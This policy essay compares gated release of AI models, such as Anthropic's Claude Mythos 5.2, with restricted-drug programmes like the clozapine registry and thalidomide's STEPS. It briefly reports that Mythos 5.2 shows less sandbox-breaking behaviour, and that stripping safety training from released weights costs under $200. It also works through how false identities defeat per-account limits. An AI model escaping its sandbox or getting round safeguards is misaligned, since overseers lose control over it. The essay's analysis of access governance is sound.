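# Releasing AI models only to approved users: what restricted drugs, hazardous materials and earlier AI releases show

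## What gated release is and what makes a hazard dose-sensitive

Gated release is the practice of supplying a product only to users approved in advance, on conditions that continue after approval. It has long been used for medicines and hazardous materials, and more recently for artificial intelligence. Since 9 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic has sold one model in two forms. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, only approved organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.2 directly, and the two differ only in their safeguards, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Fable comes with safeguard classifiers, separate programs that detect risky requests and block or redirect them. They stop penetration testing (trial attacks on a computer system to find its weak points), the writing of exploits and most biology research, as Help Net Security's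 *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports, and an older Claude model answers instead. In the first version, released in June 2026, the substitute lacked the reasoning ability to complete such requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Organisations that want Mythos apply through Anthropic's verification programme, which lets approved users work with fewer safeguards. Approval does not necessarily remove every safeguard. Mediasat says Mythos has "no such restrictions", but Anthropic wrote when it launched the June pair that it had lifted the safeguards "in some areas".

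### Between a ban and open release

American medicine has a formal version of the same arrangement, the Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, can require this safety programme for a medicine with serious safety concerns, a power Congress gave it in 2007. According to the FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*, only a few medicines need a REMS, and each programme deals with a specific serious risk, leaving the drug's other side effects to the ordinary labelling. In its strict form, a REMS controls the chain of supply (Congressional Research Service, 2017), but many programmes are much milder. AAFP's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, an article for family doctors, reports about 75 programmes in late 2014, of which 36 only informed people through letters, websites and fact sheets. The other 39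 gated access by requiring clinicians or health care settings to obtain certification before prescribing.

Without its REMS, a drug of this kind would not have been approved or would be withdrawn, according to the FDA's *Roles of Different Participants in REMS*. A REMS therefore allows the sale of a new drug that would otherwise be kept off the market. The FDA may also impose a REMS on a drug already on sale when new safety information appears, restricting its sale to avoid a ban. RAPS's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development*, a handbook for regulatory staff, describes the result as "more tiered, nuanced controls" in place of a choice between on the market and off it.

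Staged release is another middle course, in which the developer widens access over time while studying what goes wrong at each step. *Policy Approaches*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), distinguishes it from "structured access", under which a regime determines who may run a model, who may fine-tune it (train it further on new data) and who may build it into other products. Structured access is nearly the same as gated release. A supplier can combine a gate with stages, as Anthropic did in June when it released Mythos 5 first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers and announced that it would soon extend access.

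An AI model can be openly released in two ways. The developer can offer it as a hosted service that anyone may pay to use, as Anthropic does with Fable, and can still monitor use and cut off access. The developer can also release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer monitor or limit their use, or recall them. Anthony Barrett, in a comment that NTIA cites, therefore urged developers to withhold the weights until a period of secured or structured access had passed without substantial harm.

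NTIA also records the arguments for and against restricting model weights. Supporters expect restrictions to make it harder for people to obtain biological weapons and to limit what hostile states can build on. Opponents expect less outside scrutiny of models, slower safety research, and talent and investment moving to more permissive countries. They also object that the risk persists if other countries with capable developers do not restrict weights too, and that a rule written around large models misses dangerous small ones. The models that people use to make sexual abuse imagery, for example, fall well below the 10 billion parameters at which NTIA's category of "dual-use foundation model" begins.

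### The five parts of a gate

Gates for very different products have the same five parts. The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* contains a version of each for medicines.

1. Who may enter. Vetting means checking who an applicant is and what the product is wanted for before granting access. The FDA may require that prescribers have particular training or certification, that pharmacies hold a certificate of their own, and that every patient join a registry. A registry is a list of all approved users, prescribers or suppliers, against which someone checks each supply.

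2. For what purpose. The FDA may confine a drug to hospitals, or allow a pharmacy to dispense it only on evidence of safe conditions, such as a laboratory result. Anthropic runs separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and for the life sciences. Help Net Security adds that enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. Those customers get one use of the model without getting the model.

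3. How much. A quantity limit caps what one user may obtain in a given time. For drugs whose serious risk comes from overdose or abuse, the FDA may require single-dose packs or packs that hold a set number of days' supply.

4. How use is watched. Monitored use means that the supplier or regulator records and reviews what approved users do and has the power to stop supply. Part of its job is to catch diversion, the movement of a restricted product from an approved user to someone not approved. Diversion can be as simple as a shared packet. A Brazilian information service registered three cases of birth defects from thalidomide in 2005 and 2006, and in two of them the woman had taken tablets prescribed to another person, according to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*.

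5. How it ends. A user can lose approval, and the gate itself can change or go. The manufacturer must assess a REMS within 18 months, again within three years and again in the seventh year, and the FDA can at any time demand a proposal to add, modify or remove parts of it.

Under the statute, the gate's strict elements must also be proportionate to the risk and must not unduly burden patients, especially those in rural or underserved areas. A manufacturer may not use these elements to block or delay approval of a competing generic.

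Quantity plays only a small part in these rules. The law lists six "elements to assure safe use", which make a REMS a form of gated release: certified prescribers, certified dispensers, restricted settings, evidence of safe conditions, patient monitoring and a registry. None of the six caps the amount. The packaging rules come under a separate heading and apply only where people might take too much.

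### The dose-response curve

A quantity limit assumes that the danger depends on the amount used. Toxicologists show this relationship with a dose-response curve, which plots the size or frequency of an effect against the amount of a substance. Almost anything, including water, is harmful in a large enough amount, so the term "dose-sensitive hazard" is best kept for a danger that depends strongly on how much of a product people use, how often or for how long, within the range they might realistically use.

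Paracetamol, the painkiller that Americans call acetaminophen, is dose-sensitive in this sense. *Are some people at increased risk of paracetamol-induced liver injury?* (Caparrotta, Antoine and Dear, 2017) describes how, after a normal dose, the liver converts most of the drug into two harmless compounds, which account for about 55% and 30% of what leaves the body. Between 2% and 10% becomes NAPQI, a reactive by-product that can damage the proteins in liver cells. A healthy liver neutralises NAPQI with a protective molecule called glutathione. In an overdose, the harmless routes reach capacity, so a larger share of a larger amount turns into NAPQI, and the glutathione runs down. Once glutathione is critically low, the surplus NAPQI damages the cells. The risk of harm therefore barely changes over the normal dose range, then rises sharply above it.

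Paracetamol can affect the liver even on the flat part of the curve, at normal doses. In one randomised trial of 145 patients, 4 grams a day for four days raised a liver enzyme in a significant proportion of those who took it. In another, of 205 patients, a minority had such rises, which went away as dosing continued. Caparrotta and colleagues judge the risk of clinically significant injury at normal doses to be very low, but add that nobody has established the safe dose for patients who weigh less than 50 kilograms. On the steep part of the curve, *Outcomes from massive paracetamol overdose* (Marks, Dargan and colleagues, 2017), a retrospective study of 545 overdose patients, found liver injury more often at higher blood levels of the drug. Hospitals routinely give such patients an antidote, so the curve would presumably be steeper without treatment.

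Paracetamol suits a quantity limit because there is a gap between the amount that relieves a headache and the amount that severely damages the liver. A seller can cap purchases within that gap with almost no effect on ordinary users. Where the useful and harmful amounts overlap, any cap low enough to protect people also takes away the benefit.

### Hazards that a smaller amount does not cure

Thalidomide, a sedative that caused an epidemic of birth defects around 1960, has no such gap for a woman in early pregnancy. *Teratology* describes it as minimally toxic to adults and highly toxic to the embryo. The dangerous period runs from day 20 to day 36 after fertilisation, and researchers think that exposure outside it does not damage the embryo, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. Within those days a single 50-milligram tablet was enough to cause birth defects, as *Molecular Mechanisms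 of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* reports, so a limit of one tablet per customer would not have prevented them.

The danger of a drug like thalidomide depends on who takes it and when, so vetting is the most suitable part of gated release, repeated for as long as supply continues. Under the American programme, women who could become pregnant must register, complete a confidential survey every month and have a negative pregnancy test, according to *Thalidomide—Then and Now*. Keeping supplies small may still help a little, because it leaves fewer spare tablets for somebody else to take.

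Other drugs harm a few people whom nobody can reliably identify beforehand. Caparrotta and colleagues contrast these "idiosyncratic" reactions, which occur only in susceptible patients, with the harm caused by paracetamol. Clozapine, an antipsychotic, is the standard example. In a small minority of patients it causes a dangerous fall in the white blood cells that fight infection, and regular blood counts can reveal the fall in time to stop the drug. Vetting people before they receive the drug does little to prevent this harm, so safety depends mostly on monitoring and on someone having the power to act on a bad result.

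The FDA's own example of a REMS is a similar case. Zyprexa Relprevv, a long-acting injection for schizophrenia, can cause delirium, heavy sedation or coma. The risk is below 1% but comes with every injection, and in clinical studies the symptoms appeared within three hours. Only certified facilities that can observe the patient for at least three hours may give it. The number of injections still matters. If each injection carries an independent risk *p*, the chance of at least one reaction over *n* injections is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which grows with *n* even though no single injection is dangerous because of its size.

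Three of the best-known gated drugs, thalidomide, clozapine and isotretinoin (an acne medicine that harms the embryo), are thus not dose-sensitive in the strict sense. Their records provide evidence about vetting, testing and monitoring. Evidence about quantity limits has to come from products whose danger depends on how much one buyer can accumulate, such as paracetamol, which is sold in limited pack sizes, and pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that people turn into methamphetamine.

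### What "dose" could mean for an AI model

An AI model has no obvious milligram. At least four quantities could take its place.

One is the computation spent on a task. Mediasat reports that Fable 5.2 worked around the clock for eight days after an Anthropic engineer asked it to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. Suppliers already meter computation by charging per token, a chunk of text, and setting weekly usage limits for subscribers, as Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. These measures look more like commercial rationing than safety caps. The restriction on Mythos 5.2's fast mode comes closer to a safety cap. Only organisations in the verification programmes may use this mode, which produces output more quickly at double the price.

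Another candidate is the number of copies working at once. The operating system took more than 1,000 subagents, copies that each handled a piece of the job. A similar team took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check, which had taken an earlier research version of Claude 11 days. The model had also changed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the extra copies contributed. The formula for injections gives a rough idea of why they might matter. If one attempt at a harmful task has a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Copies of a single model probably tend to fail in the same places, which would lower that figure.

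Dose could also mean the number of users. Each additional organisation might be malicious or careless, or might have its credentials stolen, however little it uses the model. A cap on this kind of dose limits the number of approved users but not how much each one uses the model. Similarly, the first factor the FDA must consider in deciding whether a drug needs a REMS is the estimated size of the population likely to use it.

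The last candidate is the safeguards removed, which is what Anthropic's gate controls. Fable and Mythos have the same standard price per token, and approval changes what the model will do, regardless of how much it is used. Removing safeguards is more like handing over stronger tablets than more of them. It is also hard to measure, because Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and maintains that the safeguards are just as robust, so a count of blocks doesn't measure their strength.

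Calling any of these a dose is an analogy that still needs to be tested for each danger separately. It would hold where a little use is nearly harmless and the harm rises steeply past some amount, as might be true of searching a very large body of code for flaws. It would fail where a single answer is enough to do the harm, such as one reply containing a working exploit. That reply would be like the 50-milligram tablet, and no usable token limit would be low enough to prevent it.

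## Theory: when vetting users should work, and how far the comparison with drugs goes

A supplier has to rely on choosing its users well when no limit on quantity would prevent the harm. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose users for AI, but they disagree about what to rank, whom to favour and who should decide.

### Proposals for deciding who gets access

*Sharing Powerful AI Models*, an early proposal by Shevlane, has little to do with vetting users. It describes structured access, a middle course between publishing a model and keeping it secret, in which people use and study the model while it stays in the developer's possession. Shevlane's example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through an API (application programming interface), so that users sent inputs to OpenAI's copy and got the outputs back. OpenAI could forbid uses such as targeted political advertising,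 watch for violations and cut off violators. The main advantage is that a developer that still holds the model can later withdraw it or narrow what it may do. This matters to Shevlane because of the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that the effects of a technology become apparent only when they are already irreversible. He also suggests that a neutral third party could take over the decisions about permitted uses, which OpenAI was making alone.

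Differential access is a strategy for releasing AI models with hacking skills that gives priority to people who need the models to defend themselves. Its advocates want developers to promote low-risk capabilities to everyone, manage access to riskier ones through checks and tiers, and deny access to the most dangerous ones by default, with exceptions for a few defenders. A defender's priority depends on how securely it can handle the model and how many others rely on that defender. The maker of a phone operating system ranks high on both criteria. A water utility may badly need help but be unable to use the model safely, so it benefits mainly through its software suppliers. Advocates also consider refusing access a risk, because attackers may steal or build a similar model while defenders have none.

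Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, propose an "access assessment matrix" to help companies make such choices consistently. It pairs each style of access (chatting with a model, fine-tuning it, downloading its weights) with each group of users (the public, research organisations, governments). The company would evaluate the risk of each pairing and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking access. Kembery and Reed thought that companies' existing decisions were ad hoc and opaque. OpenAI's safety framework, for instance, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for deciding whom to trust. They add that a company may prefer a looser regime simply because it brings in more customers.

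The matrix would be hard to fill in. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, concede that evidence on the risks and benefits of different styles of access is generally lacking. They also warn against treating access as a single scale from closed to open, because risk need not rise evenly along it and users may be able to infer one part of a model from access to another.

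For biology, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose a more definite scheme in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. They sort tools into four levels of risk and say who should have access to the tools at each level.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
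| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes that nobody has tested by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on what different variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to need the tool |

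At every level above the lowest, Carter and Butchello let a developer relax the vetting by one step if it keeps the model on its own servers. They reason that the developer can then monitor queries and keep the safeguards in place, whereas anyone with the full model can remove them. Their checks get stricter by level, from an institutional affiliation, to proof of identity and a link to the scientific community, to a review of project plans. They took these methods from companies that make DNA to order. Even at level 4, they ask for less than those companies often require for risky sequences, where a biosafety officer may have to sign an approval.

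Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that developers should not classify their own models. They sort models into tiers by purpose. Anyone may download models for learning, which have deliberately limited abilities. Researchers and businesses may use models for exploration, with registration and monitoring that become stricter as the models become more capable. Only vetted organisations may use frontier models, and they can't download them. A regulator would judge each model on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record, then assign the tier based on whichever of these was most worrying. A developer therefore couldn't get a powerful model into the open tier by calling it educational. Toh and Jain prefer that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign the tiers, because nobody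 independent checks the tiers developers choose for themselves, and legal thresholds are coarse and slow to change.

### Vetting in an invented example

Someone has to tell harmful applicants from honest ones, whoever sets the tiers. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people apply to use a model and 20 of them intend harm. The supplier rejects 90% of the harmful applicants and, by mistake, 5% of the honest ones. It therefore stops 18 harmful applicants and admits two. It also rejects 499 of the 9,980 honest applicants, about 28 for each harmful one it stops.

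That ratio is high mainly because harmful applicants are rare. If 200 of the 10,000 applicants intended harm, the same checks would refuse fewer than three honest people for each harmful one. In general, if a share *p* of applicants intend harm, and the supplier refuses a share *d* of them and a share *f* of honest applicants, it refuses *f*(1 − *p*) / (*dp*) honest applicants for each harmful one.

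Leaving aside the cost of the checks, vetting is worthwhile if one harmful user would do more than 28 times as much damage as one honest user would do good. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon probably meets that condition on any plausible figures, but one whose worst use is writing spam may not. This calculation counts all honest users equally. Advocates of differential access would dispute that, because refusing the person who maintains a widely used piece of software leaves everyone who runs it exposed.

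The risk from the two harmful users who got in depends on what one person can do. If each harmful user has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others, vetting cuts the chance of at least one disaster from 88% to 19%. If each has a 50% chance, the figure after vetting is still 75%. Vetting therefore works best where most harmful users would fail to cause a disaster even with access.

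Rejected applicants can also try again. Someone with a 10% chance of approval has a 65% chance of at least one approval in ten independent attempts. To prevent this, the supplier has to recognise that all ten applications came from the same person.

### A limit per account depends on the identity check

Suppose there is also a quantity limit of 10 units of use per account, and that the harm takes 100 units. The two harmful users have 20 units between them, which is far too few even if they cooperate. An attacker would have to pool ten accounts.

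Those accounts need not belong to ten people. If the supplier approves one in ten of an attacker's applications, 100 applications will yield ten accounts on average. An attacker who can invent convincing honest applicants does far better, because the supplier approves 95% of those, and 11 applications are usually enough. The expected cost of getting round the limit is

(*T* / *L*) × (*c* / *a*),

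where *T* is the amount the harm requires, *L* the limit per account, *c* the cost of each application under a fresh identity and *a* the chance of approval. Halving the limit doubles the attacker's cost, but it also halves what every honest user can do. Making false identities a hundred times more expensive raises the attacker's cost a hundredfold, and an honest applicant, who already has a real identity, pays little for it. If identities cost almost nothing, ten of them cost almost nothing too. If the supplier could tie each account to one real person, a lone attacker would be stuck at 10 units and would have to recruit nine accomplices or steal their accounts.

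The limit also needs to specify the period it covers. If users get 10 units a month and the results of their work remain usable, one user can reach 100 units in ten months without using a false name.

Some proposals for AI check identity only once use is heavy, when they should check it first. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) includes a scheme in which cloud companies verify the identity and plans of customers whose use of computing power passes a threshold. Carter and Butchello similarly suggest extra verification for high-volume users. Someone who splits the work among small accounts never reaches the threshold. The 2025 scheme also has cloud companies log all use under unique identities, but the logs would expose the splitting only if the identities were real.

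Checks on companies have a similar weakness. Exporters of AI chips already vet their customers, mostly by collecting documents to confirm that a buyer is not a front for someone under restrictions, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). If the data are incomplete or out of date, even more thorough automated checks can miss sophisticated buyers who hide behind complex corporate structures, so one owner with ten subsidiaries may look like ten customers.

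### The case for comparing AI with drugs

People who want to regulate AI like medicine care mainly about who has to prove that a product is safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, compares foundation models (general-purpose AI models such as GPT-4) with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It concludes that the models are at least as complex, more novel and potentially as dangerous. Before selling a device in this class, a company must convince the FDA that the device is safe and effective. This gives the company a reason to tell the regulator what it knows, and the regulator learns from each application. One interviewee complained that with AI, the burden of proof falls on civil society after release.

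The idea has had some official support. NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024) recommends considering both review before sale and incident reporting afterwards, at least for high-risk AI. It also warns that even requiring developers to notify a regulator in advance could slow development. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on approval rules for the most advanced models, favours "earnest consideration" of such rules, with several preparatory steps first.

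In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls cars, aeroplanes and drugs the best analogy for AI at its current stage because they are essential to the economy but can kill large numbers of people if designed or operated badly. He proposes a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Qualified third parties would test the largest models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block or reverse a release. These powers raise constitutional and political objections.

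All this supports testing the product, but only indirectly supports vetting the user. The FDA does both, but separately, and the proper precedent for Claude Mythos is the REMS, not the approval of new drugs. The FAA likewise certifies aircraft and licenses pilots, and Amodei draws only on the aircraft certification. His later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, limits on self-improving AI, and the pace of the whole field. None of these five principles concerns the choice of customers. He comes closest to gated release when he writes that the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear materials that could be turned into weapons, and that tougher measures may then be necessary.

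The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges shortcomings in the FDA model. Only large companies can easily afford the approval process, and about a quarter of FDA advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period. A more basic problem is that there is no agreement on where the paths to harm start for a foundation model. With drugs and devices, they all start when the product reaches consumers, and the FDA can intervene at that point. Some of the paths for a foundation model may start in training, before there are any customers to vet.

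### Five differences that evidence can test

A restricted AI model differs from a restricted drug in at least five ways that could make the comparison invalid. Each difference implies something about the historical record, so we can use that record to judge how much the difference matters.

A stolen box of tablets runs out, but a stolen set of model weights can be copied indefinitely and supply the whole world. Removing the safeguards from a downloaded copy is also cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose weights Meta had published, for under $200 of computing. Access to a hosted model, however, is easier to control than a drug. The approved user has only a login, which the supplier can cancel at once, while a pharmacist has no such control over a tablet already sold. If this is right, case reports should show two different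 kinds of failure. Shared or stolen logins should cause trouble that ends soon after the supplier notices, while leaked weights should spread within days and never be recovered. A leak that was contained would count against this prediction, as would a hosted model that outsiders reconstructed from its answers.

Some applicants are trying to defeat the vetting, whereas a patient on clozapine wants the blood test to work. The FDA concentrates on product reliability and accidental misuse, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. An attacker studies the application form, so the 90% rejection rate for harmful applicants in the example would probably soon fall. If it fell to 50%, ten of the 20 harmful applicants would get in, and the supplier would refuse about 50 honest people for each harmful one it stopped. The supplier might not notice, because it cannot count the harmful users it has failed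 to recognise. Some physical products have this problem too, since people who make methamphetamine also seek out pseudoephedrine deliberately. This argument can be tested, because it predicts that restrictions should reduce accidental and impulsive harm permanently but deliberate harm only until buyers adapt. It also predicts that well-prepared investigators posing as customers should get through more often than the supplier's own records would suggest.

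The victims of AI misuse are often third parties. A drug's side effects usually fall on the patient, who has agreed to the risk and has good reason to report them. Thalidomide, which harmed embryos, is a partial exception, but a pregnant woman normally wants to protect the embryo too. The victim of a cyberattack never agreed to the risk and may not know that the attacker used an AI model. The FDA keeps a database of adverse incidents, which NTIA says AI regulators could learn from. Such a database depends on the people closest to the harm being willing to report it. An approved user who attacks someone else won't report it, and a careless user may not report an accident either. We would therefore expect the record of restricted AI releases to show incidents coming to light through victims, outside investigators or the supplier's logs, and seldom through the user responsible. If approved users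 do readily report their own incidents, regulators can borrow more from medicine than this difference suggests.

Rivals soon build equivalent models, and Anthropic's gate applies only to its own, whereas the FDA's rules apply to every company that wants to sell a drug in the United States. Once a competitor releases a similar model without a gate, the 18 harmful applicants in the example can use that one. If this takes six months, the gate has delayed both them and the 499 honest applicants by six months. The delay is worthwhile if defenders use it to make lasting improvements, such as repairing software flaws. If so, defenders with early access should fix an unusual number of flaws before an equivalent appears, and misuse of the restricted capability should rise afterwards. If misuse stays level when the equivalent arrives, the gate was probably not preventing much misuse.

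AI models also have no agreed unit of dose. A shop can count paracetamol in grams, and a gram has the same effect from one year to the next. Computing power is one candidate unit for AI, but Toh and Jain note that the amount used to train a model becomes a poorer guide to its abilities as algorithms become more efficient. They would use it only to set the minimum tier. A cap on how much an approved customer may use has the same difficulty, because a better model does more with each token. Even where harm rises steeply past some amount of use, a cap works only if that amount stays roughly the same from one model to the next, which experiments can measure. If it falls towards zero with each new model, a cap that was safe when the supplier set it will eventually allow a single account to cause the full harm.

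## Patient registries: clozapine, thalidomide, isotretinoin and sodium oxybate

A drug registry controls who can take a drug, and because every patient must be on it, its operator can also count how many people took the drug and how many were harmed. The American programmes for clozapine, thalidomide and isotretinoin mainly test vetting and monitoring. The programme for sodium oxybate, a narcolepsy medicine that is dangerous in excess, comes closer to testing a quantity limit.

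### Clozapine: no blood, no drug

Clozapine helps some people with schizophrenia who have not responded to other drugs. In the pivotal trial, 30% of such patients responded to it within six weeks, compared with 4% of those on an older drug, according to Honigfeld, Arellano and colleagues (1998), in *Reducing Clozapine-Related Morbidity and Mortality*. Its major drawback is that it can cause agranulocytosis, a fall in neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) to fewer than 500 per cubic millimetre of blood. Research before the drug went on sale in the United States put the risk at 1% to 2%. Up to half of the patients died when doctors diagnosed the condition only after an infection had begun, but none died when a blood test detected it before then and they promptly stopped taking the drug.

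The FDA therefore approved clozapine in 1989 on condition that the manufacturer set up a surveillance system, the Clozaril National Registry. Supply worked like this:

1. A physician, a pharmacist and a quality assurance chairperson registered together and agreed to follow the rules.
2. The physician registered the patient, and the registry's staff searched the database for any earlier episode. A patient who had already had a severe reaction could not have the drug again, because a second episode tends to come on faster and more aggressively.
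3. The patient had a first blood test. Treatment could start only if the white cell count was above 3,500.
4. Every week the patient had another test. The physician sent the result to the pharmacist, who then dispensed tablets for seven days.
5. Treatment could continue only while the count stayed above 3,000. If it fell below 2,000, the patient had to stop for good.
6. The registry's staff went through the records afterwards, looking for missing tests or for prescriptions that continued after a low count. They could retrain a careless clinic or strike it off.

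The seven-day supply was meant to bring patients back for their next test, rather than to limit quantity. Patients who skipped the test soon ran out of tablets, so nobody had to track them down to enforce testing.

The check on entry did very little compared with the weekly test. *Effects of the clozapine national registry system on incidence of deaths*, an earlier account of the same registry, reports that the check led to 28 refusals in five years, 15 of which staff reversed after seeing more data. That leaves 13 people refused, against about 99,500 treated. Clinics mostly did the weekly test. Honigfeld and colleagues put adherence at 97%, compared with an estimated 30% to 45% in the 1970s, when doctors did not yet appreciate the value of close monitoring. The earlier account makes a weaker claim, that 97% of clinics had high overall adherence.

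### How many deaths the clozapine registry prevented

Between February 1990 and December 1994, 99,502 registered patients took clozapine. Of these, 382 (0.38%) developed agranulocytosis and 12 died of it despite having had the required tests. Honigfeld and colleagues compare these figures with an expected 995 cases and 149 deaths, which would mean that the registry prevented 137 deaths, but the expected figures are much less certain than the counts.

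The 995 cases come from applying the bottom of the old range, 1%, to every patient. *Clozapine-induced agranulocytosis*, a medical review, cites lower rates from other studies: 0.8% after one year in an American study, 0.7% in Italy, 0.21% in China and 0.4% in a meta-analysis of 36 studies with more than 260,000 patients. If 0.4% is the normal rate, the registry prevented hardly any cases. It may not be, since many patients in the meta-analysis presumably had regular blood tests too. The registry's own 0.38% probably also understates the risk, because it divides the cases by everyone who had ever registered, including people who had started a few weeks before the count closed.

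The death rate has a stranger origin. Honigfeld and colleagues took it from patients who developed agranulocytosis on mianserin, an antidepressant, about 20% of whom died. They concede that those patients differed from people with schizophrenia. But 20% of 995 is 199. The published figure of 149 is 15% of 995, and the paper does not explain the difference. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

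| Assumed share of patients who develop agranulocytosis | Assumed share of those who die | Deaths expected | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20%, as with mianserin | 199 | 187 |
| 1% | 15%, which gives the published figure | 149 | 137 |
| 0.8%, as in the American study | 20% | 159 | 147 |
| 0.38%, so that the registry prevented no cases at all | 20% | 76 | 64 |
| 0.38% | 10%, a guess that allows for better hospital care | 38 | 26 |

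A milder fall in white cells, which often comes before agranulocytosis, was about as common as in the earlier research (2.95% of patients against 2.8%), but it led to agranulocytosis less often. This is some support for the registry, since we'd expect the same pattern if doctors were stopping the drug in time. Sources disagree about how much time doctors have. Honigfeld and colleagues describe a gradual fall, often over several weeks, while SMI Adviser, a guidance service for clinicians, says the count usually drops to zero suddenly, which a weekly test could easily miss.

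Weekly testing also makes the death rate per case look lower than it is, because it detects short-lived episodes that nobody would otherwise have noticed, and these count as cases the patient survived. The analysis was not independent either. The manufacturer ran the registry and funded the paper, and four of the paper's five authors had worked for the company. The registry very probably saved lives, but an estimate in the dozens is easier to defend than 137.

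### What the clozapine gate cost, and why the FDA removed it

Deaths from agranulocytosis are only part of the harm to count, because patients who never get clozapine can be harmed too. Honigfeld and colleagues give figures that allow a rough estimate of under-prescribing. About 1.5 million Americans had schizophrenia, and standard drugs did not work for at least 10% to 20% of them, or 150,000 to 300,000 people. In five years 99,502 patients had tried clozapine, between a third and two thirds of those who might have benefited. The registry was surely not the only reason more patients didn't try it. Some would have refused weekly blood tests under any rules, and the drug has other serious side effects.

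Suicide causes up to half of all deaths among people with schizophrenia. An analysis of 67,072 registered patients found that suicide fell so far among those taking clozapine that their overall death rate came close to that of the general population. Patients who kept attending weekly blood tests may have been more stable to begin with, so clozapine probably explains only part of the drop. Even so, restricting access could have caused as many deaths as it prevented if it kept enough patients from taking clozapine. The registry could not be used to detect this because it held no records of people who never started the drug.

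Some patients lost access to clozapine after they had started it. Black populations tend to have lower neutrophil counts than White populations, which had supplied the reference values. Psychiatric Times' *FDA Officially Removes REMS Requirement for Clozapine* quotes Weiden, a clinician, as saying that people in the supply chain often mistook normal counts in Black patients for dangerous ones and stopped treatment abruptly. In the invented example, these patients would be honest applicants whom the supplier turns away by mistake. The mistakes mainly affected Black patients.

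The FDA relaxed the schedule over the years. Under the later programme, patients had tests weekly for six months, fortnightly for the next six and monthly after that. Prescribers had to register, take a training course and pass a quiz, which together generally took less than an hour, according to SMI Adviser. *Clozapine-induced agranulocytosis* puts the risk after the first year at 0.39 cases per 1,000 patients a year. With monthly testing, that is roughly one case for every 31,000 tests. Skipping one of those tests hardly changed a patient's risk, but under the strict rule it could still delay the tablets. The programme's change of computer system in 2021 was also faulty.

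In February 2025 the FDA announced that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the programme, ending what Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025) calls a "long and determined advocacy effort". The programme formally ended on 13 June. The FDA (2025) explained that since 1989 prescribers had come to understand clozapine's risk, and that medical training and guidelines now covered it. Its review found that the risk is greatest in the first months but never reaches zero, and that frequent blood tests are still necessary. The agency drew on 20 years of data from several health systems, including the Department of Veterans Affairs. It also consulted a committee in November 2024, whose members generally wanted the blood tests to continue but saw no further need for the paperwork and training. Patients and carers said at the same meeting that the programme could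 get in the way of treatment.

The FDA still recommends blood tests but no longer makes access to clozapine depend on them. On its reasoning, a restriction can become unnecessary once users have learned from it what to do. That is plausible for clozapine, because a doctor who understands agranulocytosis has good reason to look for it. It would not be plausible for a restriction meant to stop people who intend harm, because learning more would not make them harmless. It is not yet known whether doctors will test as often now that they don't have to, and this is harder to find out because nobody now keeps a complete list of American clozapine patients and their blood counts.

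### Thalidomide: a low count and the wrong denominator

In 1998, almost four decades after thalidomide caused an epidemic of birth defects, the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy. The manufacturer had to supply it through the System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety (STEPS), which registered prescribers, pharmacies and patients. The programme requires repeated pregnancy tests, much as clozapine requires repeated blood tests. A clozapine test finds damage while it can still be reversed, but by the time a pregnancy test is positive, exposure may already have begun. The programme therefore depends on contraception, with the tests as a second safeguard.

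Doctors soon came to use thalidomide mainly against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that mostly affects older people. They use lenalidomide, a related drug with a similar programme, for the same disease. Most patients on these registries are therefore men, or women past childbearing age, and could not become pregnant. The number of pregnancies per registered patient would be low even if the programmes did nothing, so a more useful figure is the pregnancy rate among women who could conceive, who are a small minority of patients.

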